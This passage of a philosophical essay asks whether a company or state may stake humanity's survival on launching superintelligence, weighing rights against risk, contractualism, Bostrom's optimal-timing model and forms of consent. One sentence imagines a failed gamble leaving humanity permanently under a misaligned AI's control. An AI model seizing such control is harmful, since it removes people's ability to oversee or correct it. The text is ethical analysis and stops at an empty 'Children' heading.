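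Smith's solution is to measure some risks by how abnormal the harm would be. If the toaster killed the neighbour, there would have to be an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, whereas if the man playing roulette killed the neighbour, no further explanation would be needed, however many revolvers he chose from, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts whose harmful outcome would need little or no special explanation.

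Smith's account fits an unverified AI rather well. If an actor deployed a superhuman system that nobody understood and it killed everyone, the outcome would not be puzzling. A company could answer that its tests and monitoring are like a high fence along the river where the chemical is dumped, so that a catastrophe would require several unusual failures. The argument would then be about how good the safeguards are, which outsiders can examine more easily than a bare probability. But Smith accepts that, with a good enough fence, dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights even if the chance of harming someone were still 63%. That seems far too permissive when the harm is extinction. Smith mentions that someone could also accept a limit on probability, and for extinction both the safeguards and the limit would be needed.

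### The Faust parameter

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver wants to jump a bridge with a family in the back, which would save them only five minutes. Häggström acknowledges that a new AI model might do much more good than that. He still thinks the head of an AI company should show more restraint than the driver because, besides not having asked for the consent of those at risk, the executive has no reliable probability to go on and is staking far more lives.

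In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson originally defined the Faust parameter more narrowly than Häggström does, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His own figure was 2%. Some readers took this for an estimate of the actual danger, so he distinguished the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He separately estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

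A Faust parameter describes one person's preferences. Aaronson would love to know the true quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang, but someone who has never wondered about either might accept no risk at all for the answers. Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% gives that person no reason to accept any.

Häggström's point that such risks accumulate can be made exact. If each release has an independent probability *p* of causing extinction, the probability that at least one of *n* releases does so is

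1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% risk, 35 releases carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Keeping the combined risk to 2% would require limiting each release to about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700.

*Rights and Risk* (McKerlie, 1986) describes the same pattern with a single victim. In "repeated non-offenses", an example David Lewis suggested to McKerlie, someone performs a series of acts that are each below the limit but together very dangerous. In "conspiracies", the acts come from different people. AI development combines the two, since several companies each release a series of models. Each company could truthfully say that none of its releases carried more than a 2% risk, even if all the companies' releases together had made extinction more likely than survival.

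The 51% figure assumes that the risks of each release are independent. If the 2% were instead the chance that all models of a certain kind are lethal, and the first release would reveal it, then 35 releases would carry the same 2% risk as one, and surviving the first would be strong evidence that the rest were safe. But new models are more capable than old ones, so a harmless release is only weak evidence about its successors, and the risk per release may well be rising. Either way, a limit on the risk of each release needs to come with a limit on the risk of the whole series, which no single company can enforce.

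### Paying for the risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), McCarthy responds to the paralysis problem differently, keeping the right against all risk but denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I owe you compensation, and the best explanation of the debt is that I infringed your right. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so very little good is enough to justify a Sunday drive. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger.

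Critics object that McCarthy's account makes rights too weak, since a wish for toast is apparently enough to outweigh one. Gambling with humanity's survival raises the opposite worry, because the burden is enormous. McCarthy allows that some burdens may be so great that no amount of good could justify them, but an actor who thinks that everyone will otherwise die can claim that the good is enormous too. On this account, a sufficiently desperate gamble might therefore be permissible, provided that the actor compensates the people it harms.

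That condition is impossible to meet, because a failed gamble would leave nobody to compensate, not even the victims' heirs. After a fatal road accident, a driver or an insurer can at least support the victim's children. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair. If this rule applied to each victim separately, it would bring back the paralysis problem, because nobody can repair a road death either. It is more plausible as a rule about whole societies, which can recover from road deaths but not from extinction.

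The actor might pay people in advance for the risk itself. Suppose that everyone would accept $10 for a one in a million chance of death. Paying everyone for a risk of that size from the company's model would cost $80 billion, which this industry could perhaps afford. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person and $800 trillion in total, several times what the world produces in a year. But the rate would rise with the risk, because people can't use the money if they die, and many would refuse a 50% chance of death at any price. A payment also buys nothing from people who have not agreed to take it, so whether paying could justify the risk depends on their consent.

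Nozick also required compensation for some people who are stopped from imposing risks. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he allowed a community's main protection agency to stop people from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement puts everyone nearby at risk, but held that the agency must compensate the people it stops. By analogy, governments that halted a frontier AI company's work might owe the company compensation, which they could pay, whereas the company could not compensate anyone if its gamble ended humanity.

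### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts by assuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He asks when they do, and reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler ones.

Weighing a risk against the total benefit is not enough, since that would allow an actor to endanger one person for another's profit. Requiring that the benefit to each exposed person outweigh the risk is too strict. A stranger's driving does nothing for you, so you could forbid it, and the stranger could forbid yours, even though you both gain from an arrangement in which everyone may drive. The risks people exchange don't have to be of the same kind. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, and buy the product of another factory whose neighbors put up with its fumes. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social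 system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He also requires the system to be equitable, giving each person a fair share of the advantages. This rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

Hansson's criterion explains, without setting a probability threshold, why driving is permissible and Russian roulette is not. It also requires the actor to give sufficient reasons for exposing each particular person to the risk, not just to show that the risk is acceptable in general.

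A pivotal act has some claim to fairness, because the actor runs the same risk of death as everybody else, and everybody gets to live if the act works. A company that keeps the profits from its models has a weaker claim. But it is hard to find a system of risk-taking to which the act could belong. A bus driver in Lima has no machine with which to take a similar gamble in return. And if the system let anyone sufficiently alarmed about other people's AI risk everyone's life to stop it, she would not benefit for long. If ten actors each used this permission once, at a 5% risk, she would have about a 40% chance of being killed.

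When people ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models, Aaronson fairly replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car either. Hansson's criterion suggests an answer, because those technologies became part of a continuing exchange in which people could see the accidents, demand seat belts and share in the benefits. An AI model no more dangerous than a car could join that exchange, but one that caused human extinction would end it.

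### If the gamble lowers the risk

The best argument for the gambler is that a right not to be exposed to risk doesn't apply when the gamble lowers everyone's risk. If the default risk really is 90% and the gamble would cut the total to 40%, it is odd to complain that the gambler has violated your right by reducing the danger you are in.

Whether this works depends on what it means to risk someone's death, an ambiguity that Hansson mentions in a note and leaves unresolved. If it means making the death more probable, the gamble does not risk anyone's death. If it means doing something that might cause the death, the gamble exposes everyone to a chance of being killed by the actor, whatever would have happened otherwise. Smith uses the causal meaning. The risk that the man with the toaster imposes on his neighbour is the risk that the toast will cause a fatal fire, separate from any risk of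 fire the neighbour already faced.

A rescue case shows the appeal of the gambler's reading. A swimmer is drifting towards a weir that kills 90% of the people who go over it. A man on the bank can reach her only in a heavy boat that has a 40% chance of crushing her, and she is too far away for him to ask her. He launches the boat and it crushes her. He has killed her, but few people would say that he violated her rights. The actor who stakes humanity's survival on a private estimate of AI risk would like to be judged in the same way.

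It might still matter that the actor would do the killing. Nozick thought it wrong to infringe one person's rights even to prevent more infringements, though he left open an exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror". On that view, an actor should not risk killing people merely because someone else would probably kill them otherwise. But the usual reason for such a constraint is that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, whereas the man with the boat endangers the swimmer for her own sake.

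Not everyone exposed to the gamble is in the swimmer's position. Suppose the default risk is spread evenly over ten years, at nine percentage points a year, while the gamble's 40% would come all at once. Someone with a year to live has a 9% chance of dying from AI if nobody gambles, and a 40% chance if the actor does. The gamble raises the risk for anyone with less than about four and a half years left, so these people have a complaint even on the gambler's own reading. About 60 million people die every year, so the actor would be endangering roughly a quarter of a billion people for the sake of everybody else.

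In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the riskier the act was, partly because a riskier killing shows more disrespect for the victim and partly because it does more to undermine the victim's security. A sincere rescuer can probably answer the charge of disrespect. The objection about security is harder to answer, because people are less secure when they know that someone is willing to take a 40% chance of killing them whenever that person's own estimate seems to call for it, even if the occasion never comes.

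The comparison with rescue also assumes that the rescuer had nothing to do with the danger. Suppose a company's earlier models sped up the race and raised the default risk from 20% to 30%, and its new gamble would lower that risk to 25%. The company can say it is lowering the risk, but people would still be worse off than if it had never built any models. A man who helped push the swimmer into the river gets less credit for launching the boat to rescue her, and she has a claim against him for the danger that remains.

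Finally, suppose the swimmer can hear the man. She shouts that she knows this river, that there is no weir, and that he should keep his boat out of the water. If he launches it anyway and she is right, he has put her in mortal danger for nothing. Even if he is right about the weir, it is no longer clear that the choice was his to make. Many of the people exposed to an AI gamble put the default risk far below 90%, some after studying the arguments at length. The actor could at least find out what they think before going ahead.

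## Whether each person could reasonably object

People can have good reason to object to a risk even if they have no absolute right against it. T. M. Scanlon based a theory of right and wrong on such objections in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, called contractualism, an act is permissible only if it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

A person's complaint against a principle is, roughly, the burden it would place on her. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes a natural way to settle conflicts, in which a person can reasonably reject a principle only if her complaint is larger than anyone else's complaint against the alternative. Complaints are compared one at a time and not added together. In an example of Scanlon's, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and his rescuers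 can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as large as his, so the rescuers should interrupt the match.

### Prospects and outcomes

Complaints are harder to measure when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's complaint by the probability that she will be harmed. Aaron James defends a version of this view. Frick (2015) also defends one in *Contractualism and social risk*, using the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

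Frick thinks the doctors may choose the second vaccine, even though about a thousand children will die if they do, because it gives every child better prospects. If a doctor were treating only one child, Clara, the second vaccine would be the right choice for her, and vaccinating a million children is like making that choice a million times. But if the doctors knew which thousand children the vaccine would fail, each of those children could object to certain death.

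Frick uses a mining example to discuss an awkward consequence of the ex ante view. Suppose a mining company can pay either to rescue one trapped man or to install safety equipment that will probably save several lives over the coming years. The trapped man can object to almost certain death, while each of the other miners can object only to missing a small reduction in risk, so under the ex ante view the company should rescue him.

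Ex post contractualists look instead at how people will actually fare. If the actor knows that somebody will die, they see no reason to discount the victim's complaint because nobody knows who it will be. Michael Otsuka, whose cases Steuwer discusses, imagines a government that can stop a deadly comet in one of two ways. The first would cause a man in Florida to lose his leg, and the second would kill exactly one of forty million Californians. Otsuka would spare the Californian, whether a genetic predisposition has already settled who will die or a roulette wheel will pick the victim. Steuwer agrees only about the genetic case, where one particular person already faces certain death, though nobody can identify her. In the roulette case, no one faces more than a one in forty million chance of death before the wheel spins.

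Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid adding up harms. She argues that many of their principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest lead back to the paralysis problem because they would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

### When everyone shares one fate

Most of this dispute disappears when everyone will live or die together. In another of Otsuka's cases, a separate gun points at each of the forty million Californians, and each gun has an independent one in forty million chance of firing, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should treat the complaint of "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, as a complaint against a 63% chance of death. Ex ante contractualists consider only the one in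 forty million risk that each person faces.

If an AI gamble has a 40% chance of killing everyone, the worst-off person has a 40% chance of dying, and so does each person you could name. The two versions of contractualism therefore measure the complaint in the same way. Fried's dilemma is less of a problem here, because nobody has to add up complaints to see that a 40% chance of death is a serious burden.

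Scanlon's test compares the gamble with every alternative, not just with doing nothing. If the default risk really is 90%, the gamble improves nearly everyone's prospects, which seems to help the actor's case. But someone can still reasonably object to the gamble's 40% risk of death if a delay or an international halt would have given her better odds without placing a comparable burden on others.

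Contractualism, like a limit on probability, offers little protection against small risks of extinction. A one in a million chance of death gives each person only a weak complaint, however many people face that risk. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies the theory to charity and concludes that it favours the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, over reducing existential risk. That seems to be the right reading of the theory, since a child who is likely to catch malaria has a much stronger claim on a donor than someone whose risk of dying in an extinction would barely change. But it doesn't follow that a contractualist may raise everyone's risk by tens of percentage points.

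### Superintelligence as surgery

An actor who thinks the default risk is low might still defend a gamble. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die too. Superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

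His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

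or in other words if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life success would add. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, so that waiting buys safety but people go on dying in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

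*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 5% risk today, the model favours launching immediately. With a 50% risk it favours waiting about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%, and with a 90% risk it favours waiting about fifteen. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, a very high estimate of the danger is usually a reason to wait, provided that nobody else launches first and that safety research is getting somewhere.

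Later versions of the model also include factors such as a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after success, and tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. In most of these versions, the best choice is a modest delay. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once a system is nearly ready, because researchers could then study that system itself, and he sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as development moving to less scrupulous countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

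Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When he introduced the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that an overall judgment would need to consider other important factors, and that his planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation, and holds him responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first. Bostrom's title states the restriction, but his remark about surgery does not, and people will probably remember the remark.

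### An old woman and a girl

Averages hide how much the gamble's value to a person depends on their age. Suppose everyone who survives it would have 200 more years to live. An old woman with 5 years left gains life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 200 is more than 5, which is true for any risk *x* below 97.5%. For a girl with 75 years left, the limit is 62.5%.

If the risk is 50% and the choice is now or never, both of them gain, since each can expect 100 years from the gamble. Their interests conflict once waiting is possible. Suppose again that the risk falls by a tenth each year, and that each person's yearly chance of dying is constant, as in Bostrom's model (a crude assumption for a child). His formula then implies that the woman should want the launch immediately, while the girl should want to wait about 19 years, until the risk is down to 7%.

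An immediate launch gives the girl 100 expected years, compared with about 162 if the actor waits for her best date. Waiting until then would leave the woman about 9 expected years instead of 100. On this measure the woman has the larger complaint, 91 years against 62. A contractualist might look for the launch date that minimizes the larger of the two complaints. That date is about three and a half years away, when each would lose roughly 33 expected years compared with her own best date. The risk of killing everyone would still be about 35%. Few people would call that a reasonable compromise, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor measure of what the two stand to lose.

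Bostrom recognises this conflict, observing that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and that giving priority to the worse off would therefore bring the best date forward. But the heart patient in his comparison has no such conflict with anyone, because she can have her operation this week while another patient waits for a better surgeon. Frick's argument about Clara also relies on being able to consider each child's treatment separately. Nobody can launch a superintelligence for the old woman without launching it for everyone else too.

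### What life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before. He uses a standard formula in which the value of a life of *L* years is proportional to *L*^(1−γ), where a higher γ (gamma) means more aversion to risk. He sets γ to 0.26, a typical value from health economics.

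That is still very tolerant of risk. Someone with a γ of 0.26, who did not otherwise prefer earlier years to later ones, would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in order to double her remaining life. Suppose instead that the most she would accept is 10%, which is hardly timid. The highest risk at which the 200-year gamble is a good bet then falls a long way:

| Attitude to risk | 5 years left | 75 years left |
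|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Bostrom's typical value (γ = 0.26) | 93% | 52% |
| At most a 10% risk of death to double remaining life (γ ≈ 0.85) | 43% | 14% |

Most people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers affection between relatives and concludes that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young want an earlier one for their grandparents'. This may be right about years of life, but it leaves out other things the old woman would lose in an extinction. Her family, her language and whatever she helped to build would carry on after her ordinary death, but not if the gamble killed everyone.

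Suppose that their survival matters as much to her as 200 years of her own life, and that they are safe if nobody gambles. She then has the equivalent of 205 years without the gamble and 400 if it succeeds, so her limit falls from 97.5% to about 49%. The girl's falls from 62.5% to about 31%. (If other people's AI already threatens her family and language, that part of her complaint is weaker.)

A life table can't show how people weigh a longer life against the risk of dying sooner. Häggström expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would reply with an obscenity rather than a percentage. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, as they already do every day for lesser pleasures. Both are guessing, and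 they may not disagree, because "some risk" could mean 1%, and someone might accept that but refuse 20%.

### A bet that someone else places

Even if a bet is good for you, someone else may have no right to place it for you, as with the dose that the retired doctor slipped into your coffee. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The omission is odd because the paper's argument is built around surgery, for which doctors need the patient's consent.

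In his contractualist theory, Scanlon argues that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, partly because they usually know best what they care about, and partly because it is demeaning to have others decide for them. They can therefore object to a principle that lets anyone else stake their lives whenever the odds seem favourable, even if a particular bet would have paid off.

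Someone who wants the gamble can make a similar complaint. If the actor has to respect the girl's refusal, the old woman loses what may be her only chance of a much longer life, and she never agreed to that either. The gamble is taken for everyone or for no one, so one of them has to accept the other's choice.

But the girl objects to somebody risking her life for the old woman's benefit, while the old woman objects that the girl will not take that risk for her. People normally think they may refuse to risk their lives for a stranger, even when the stranger will die without their help. It would be odd if they lost that right because the stranger stood to gain 200 years.

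A pessimist about AI has a better reply to the girl than the old woman does. If other people's AI is likely to kill everyone, the girl's refusal endangers the pessimist as well as herself, so she is doing more than declining to help. But this reply depends on an estimate of that risk that the girl may not share.

### People who would never exist

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that civilization has barely begun and might otherwise last for a very long time.

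Contractualists have trouble agreeing with him, since somebody who never exists bears no burden and cannot reject anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepts this consequence in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argues that, for a contractualist, causing extinction is wrong because of the harm to people who do exist, such as an early or painful death, or the distress of knowing that humanity is about to end. In her view, neither the absence of future people nor the loss of civilization makes it wrong.

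A failed gamble could cause an existential catastrophe without extinction, for example by leaving humanity permanently under the control of a misaligned AI. The people born afterwards would have terrible lives, but different people would have been born without the gamble, so it would not have made any of those living under the AI worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Some contractualists reply that an actor owes justification to whoever lives with the results, and does not need to know who they are or compare their lives with other lives they could have had. If that is right, these people have a complaint, unlike people who never exist.

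Decker uses the same problem to set future people aside. A slight change in the moment of conception produces a different person, so there is no fixed group of future people that anyone could offer the choice to. He concludes that going by the preferences of people alive today is more responsible. But people alive today may well want humanity to continue. Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis does not cover this preference. Ending humanity would defeat that preference, so he has a complaint even if people who never exist do not.

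An act can also be wrong, or at least very bad, without wronging anyone in particular. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe one another, and he allowed that other things have value. Someone who accepts both his theory and Parfit's view of extinction can say that the gambler owes nothing to people who will never exist, but still has a very strong reason not to prevent their existence.

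How this reason bears on a gamble depends on what would happen without the gamble. If the gamble reduces the risk of extinction, as the pessimist believes, it also makes a long future more likely. In Bostrom's surgery case, humanity might otherwise have carried on safely for centuries while individuals died of old age. The gamble there risks that whole future to extend the lives of people now alive, and a patient who has heart surgery risks nothing comparable. Bostrom himself points out, as he argued in 2003, that from a perspective that counts future people, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

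### Whether ordinary moral theories can condemn it

Decker thinks the usual moral theories cannot consistently condemn AI development, even if it carries a substantial risk of extinction. A utilitarian's answer depends on the numbers she uses. Someone who objects on principle to endangering others faces the paralysis problem, and Decker says that once she argues about how much risk is too much, she has "acceded to consequentialism". He knows of no religious authority that has explicitly called for a halt, and he notes that in Jewish tradition rabbis made golems, artificial beings, without blame.

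A utilitarian can condemn a particular AI project on the evidence, though not every possible project in advance. In Bostrom's own model, the best choice is never to launch if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research is making almost no progress.

When he makes the charge of consequentialism, he assumes that only consequentialists may use probabilities. But Frick uses them to measure the strength of each person's complaint, without adding up different people's complaints. A pedestrian who accepts the risk from ordinary driving might still reasonably reject a rule that let people drive 100 miles an hour past a school. Her objection depends on a judgment about numbers, but she needn't approve of whichever speed produces the best total outcome. Similarly, a religious tradition that permits people to make a golem does not thereby permit them to make one that will probably kill the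 whole town.

Decker's more basic claim is that extinction only brings forward deaths that were going to happen anyway, and that the dead can't mind. This defence would also excuse murder, since every murder victim was going to die eventually and none of them minds now. The victim loses the rest of her life and the chance to decide what to do with it, and she can object to that while she is still alive.

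## What consent could mean for eight billion people

If a surgeon cut you open without your permission, it would be assault. Your permission changes that because the right not to be cut is yours to give up. If everyone alive agreed to the gamble, neither the girl with 75 years left nor the bus driver in Lima would have a complaint about it. But no actor is going to get the agreement of eight billion people, so anyone who wants to claim consent has to rely on a substitute, such as people's silence, their use of AI products, a guess at what they would say, a parent's consent on behalf of a child, or a group's decision.

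### Asking each person

The usual model is informed consent in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, over the twentieth century, it replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, a research subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Informed consent lets a patient with no medical training refuse what many expert physicians recommend, so knowing more about AI than the public would not entitle anyone to decide on the public's behalf.

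Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists the usual conditions for valid consent. The person must communicate her consent, be free from coercion, be fit to decide and paying attention, and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. Whoever wants her consent must not mislead or dominate her. Singh also asks whether consent is right if it comes from someone desperate, which matters here because only a desperate person would agree to a 40% chance of death. A patient with a fatal tumour is desperate too, and her consent to dangerous surgery is still valid, but it would be worth much less if the surgeon had poisoned her first. An actor who helped speed up the AI race, and then asks people to accept a gamble because the race is so dangerous, is uncomfortably close to that surgeon.

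Asking everyone also means deciding what happens when somebody refuses. Hansson described the dilemma in 2006, and Häggström applies it to AI. If each affected person has a veto, no large project can go ahead, because somebody will always object. Even if each person had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance of all eight billion agreeing would be about 1 in 3,000. Without a veto, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

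Hansson also objected that planners often can't tell who will be affected, but this is not a problem with extinction, which affects everyone. His other objection was that informed consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. This applies very well to the argument from pessimism. Someone asked to choose between a pivotal act and an uncontrolled race could reasonably ask why an international halt was not among the options.

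Häggström accepts the dilemma and adds that individual vetoes would have stopped technological progress. That is a good reason not to let one person block a railway, but a weaker reason to reject a veto that covers only acts with a substantial chance of killing everyone, since hardly any past progress required such acts. If every developer respected this narrower veto, nobody would build the AI that the gamble is meant to stop. The pessimist will say, probably correctly, that some developers would ignore it.

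The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the objection that it gives each person a veto. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that where it isn't, each person's say should match what she has at stake. For example, a landowner should not be able to refuse the use of land that means nothing to her when other people need it to survive.

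This gives a sensible answer for a new airport, where some people would lose their homes and others would lose a little sleep. It helps less with a gamble on survival, because nearly everyone's life is at stake. Varelius's rule stops a company from claiming a larger say because of its investment. But giving people an equal say doesn't settle how many of them have to agree, and if any interest justifies a veto, it is presumably the interest in not being killed. Varelius adds that desperate circumstances such as war might make a difference, depending on how a person's claim to her own life compares with other people's claims on it.

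### The geoengineering debate

The closest earlier case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for the field, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

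Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, thinks some critics are too quick to conclude that sulphate spraying is inherently undemocratic, because people who cannot decide something directly may still be able to consent to it in another way. Which kind of consent someone demands depends on what they think democracy is. Those who want citizens to take part in decisions themselves will insist on explicit consent, while those who are content with elected representatives may settle for hypothetical consent to the institutions. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, wanted informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009, but by 2013 they had replaced it with decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

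Wong also describes a "contextual" approach, in which the right kind of consent depends partly on the project. Explicit consent to sulphate spraying would be nearly impossible to get, so another kind may be preferable. Taken alone and applied to gambles, this reasoning has the strange consequence that someone who endangered a village would have to ask the villagers, while someone who endangered the whole planet could rely on a weaker form of consent because there were too many people to ask.

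Some of the writers Wong cites argue that research creates momentum towards deployment, so the need for legitimacy begins with the research. A frontier AI company that waited until it had a superintelligence ready before asking the public about it would be asking very late.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of geoengineering when the people refusing are the main sources of the emissions behind the crisis. This argument does not help a pessimist who wants to override the refusal of ordinary people, such as a bus driver, because the main contributors to the danger from AI are the companies and governments building it. At most, it might let others stop those companies and governments without their consent.

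### Silence and use

Tacit consent is even harder to claim for a gamble on AI than for a government, because people have no way to escape the risk. John Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its government. Singh recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism that this makes consent meaningless, since those who refuse end up under the same government as those who agree. In 1748, David Hume compared the argument to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

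Silence can be real consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, everyone knows that silence will count as agreement, and anyone can object without difficulty or penalty. No AI company has told the public that it will treat silence as permission to risk extinction.

Using a company's products is no better a sign of consent. Singh notes that people accept whatever terms a website offers because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. Those terms also cover the use of a product, and nobody would read them as covering the user's death, let alone her neighbour's. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed American adults. Among respondents who thought that companies should not build superhuman AI until it is safe, or should never build it, only 27% had never used AI tools. Most people who object to where the technology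 is going apparently use it anyway.

Wong also considers a version in which planners infer consent from other risks that people already accept. This would need an accepted technology with a comparable chance of killing everyone, and there isn't one. Wong's own objection is that whoever judges which risks are comparable decides for everybody else.

### What people would say if asked

Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being awake or well informed. For example, an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion can't consent, but she surely would if she could, and most people think this helps make the transfusion permissible.

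It is hard to explain why hypothetical consent matters. Ronald Dworkin, criticising Rawls, wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different. He also considers a subtler objection. A patient who cannot be asked would consent to treatment because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. Those reasons seem enough for the doctor to treat her, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

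Enoch answers with two more cases of unconscious patients. One is a Christian Scientist who would have refused a transfusion because his faith forbids it. The other would have refused only because he is terrified of needles, a fear he regards as a nuisance and not as part of who he is. All three patients would benefit from the blood. Enoch is confident that the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist more troubling, even if it might be right in the end. He thinks the important difference is whether the treatment goes against commitments that the patient identifies with.

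Consent also protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, which is having the final say over certain things. In his example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. If he insists, she can't justify refusing by saying that he would agree with her under better conditions, because the decision is his and he has made it. Hypothetical consent can show that an act respects what a person cares about, but it cannot replace her decision. Enoch therefore thinks hypothetical consent is "hopeless" as a basis for political authority. A ruler who governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator if he gave them no say.

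Most people would probably agree to a gamble that improved their chances of survival if they shared the actor's estimates, but those estimates are in dispute. The actor therefore can't infer everyone's consent from the fact that everyone wants to live. The sceptical forecasters stayed unconvinced after weeks of argument, so there is little reason to think that information alone would persuade everyone.

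Even people who accepted the actor's numbers might have deep convictions against the gamble. Some would think that no human being may bet all of creation, whatever the odds. The actor could not exempt them from the gamble the way a doctor can exempt a Christian Scientist from treatment.

### A patient who is awake

The more basic problem with the hospital comparison is that humanity is not unconscious. The doctor relies on what the patient would say because the patient can't answer. If the patient would wake up in an hour and could safely wait that long, the doctor should wait and ask.

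Another of Enoch's cases is closer to how many pessimists see the public, because the person at risk is awake but doesn't know about the danger. You are about to walk onto a bridge that I know is unstable. We share no language and the interpreter is late, so I hold you back by force. This seems permissible, since you would agree to it if you knew about the bridge.

But holding you back from the bridge puts you in no danger, and once the interpreter has explained, the choice is yours again. A temporary pause in AI development would be rather like that, but an act with a 40% chance of killing you endangers you and leaves you nothing to decide afterwards. Pessimists have also spent years explaining the danger in books and interviews, so people who have heard the warning and don't believe it are no longer in the position of the stranger at the bridge.

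A pessimist may answer that the public is like a patient who is awake but in no state to judge. In medicine, though, disagreeing with the doctor doesn't prove that a patient is unable to decide, and when a patient really can't, a relative or a court normally has a part in the decision.

If the plan has to stay secret, the actor is keeping people uninformed and can hardly cite their ignorance as the reason not to ask for their consent.

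### Children

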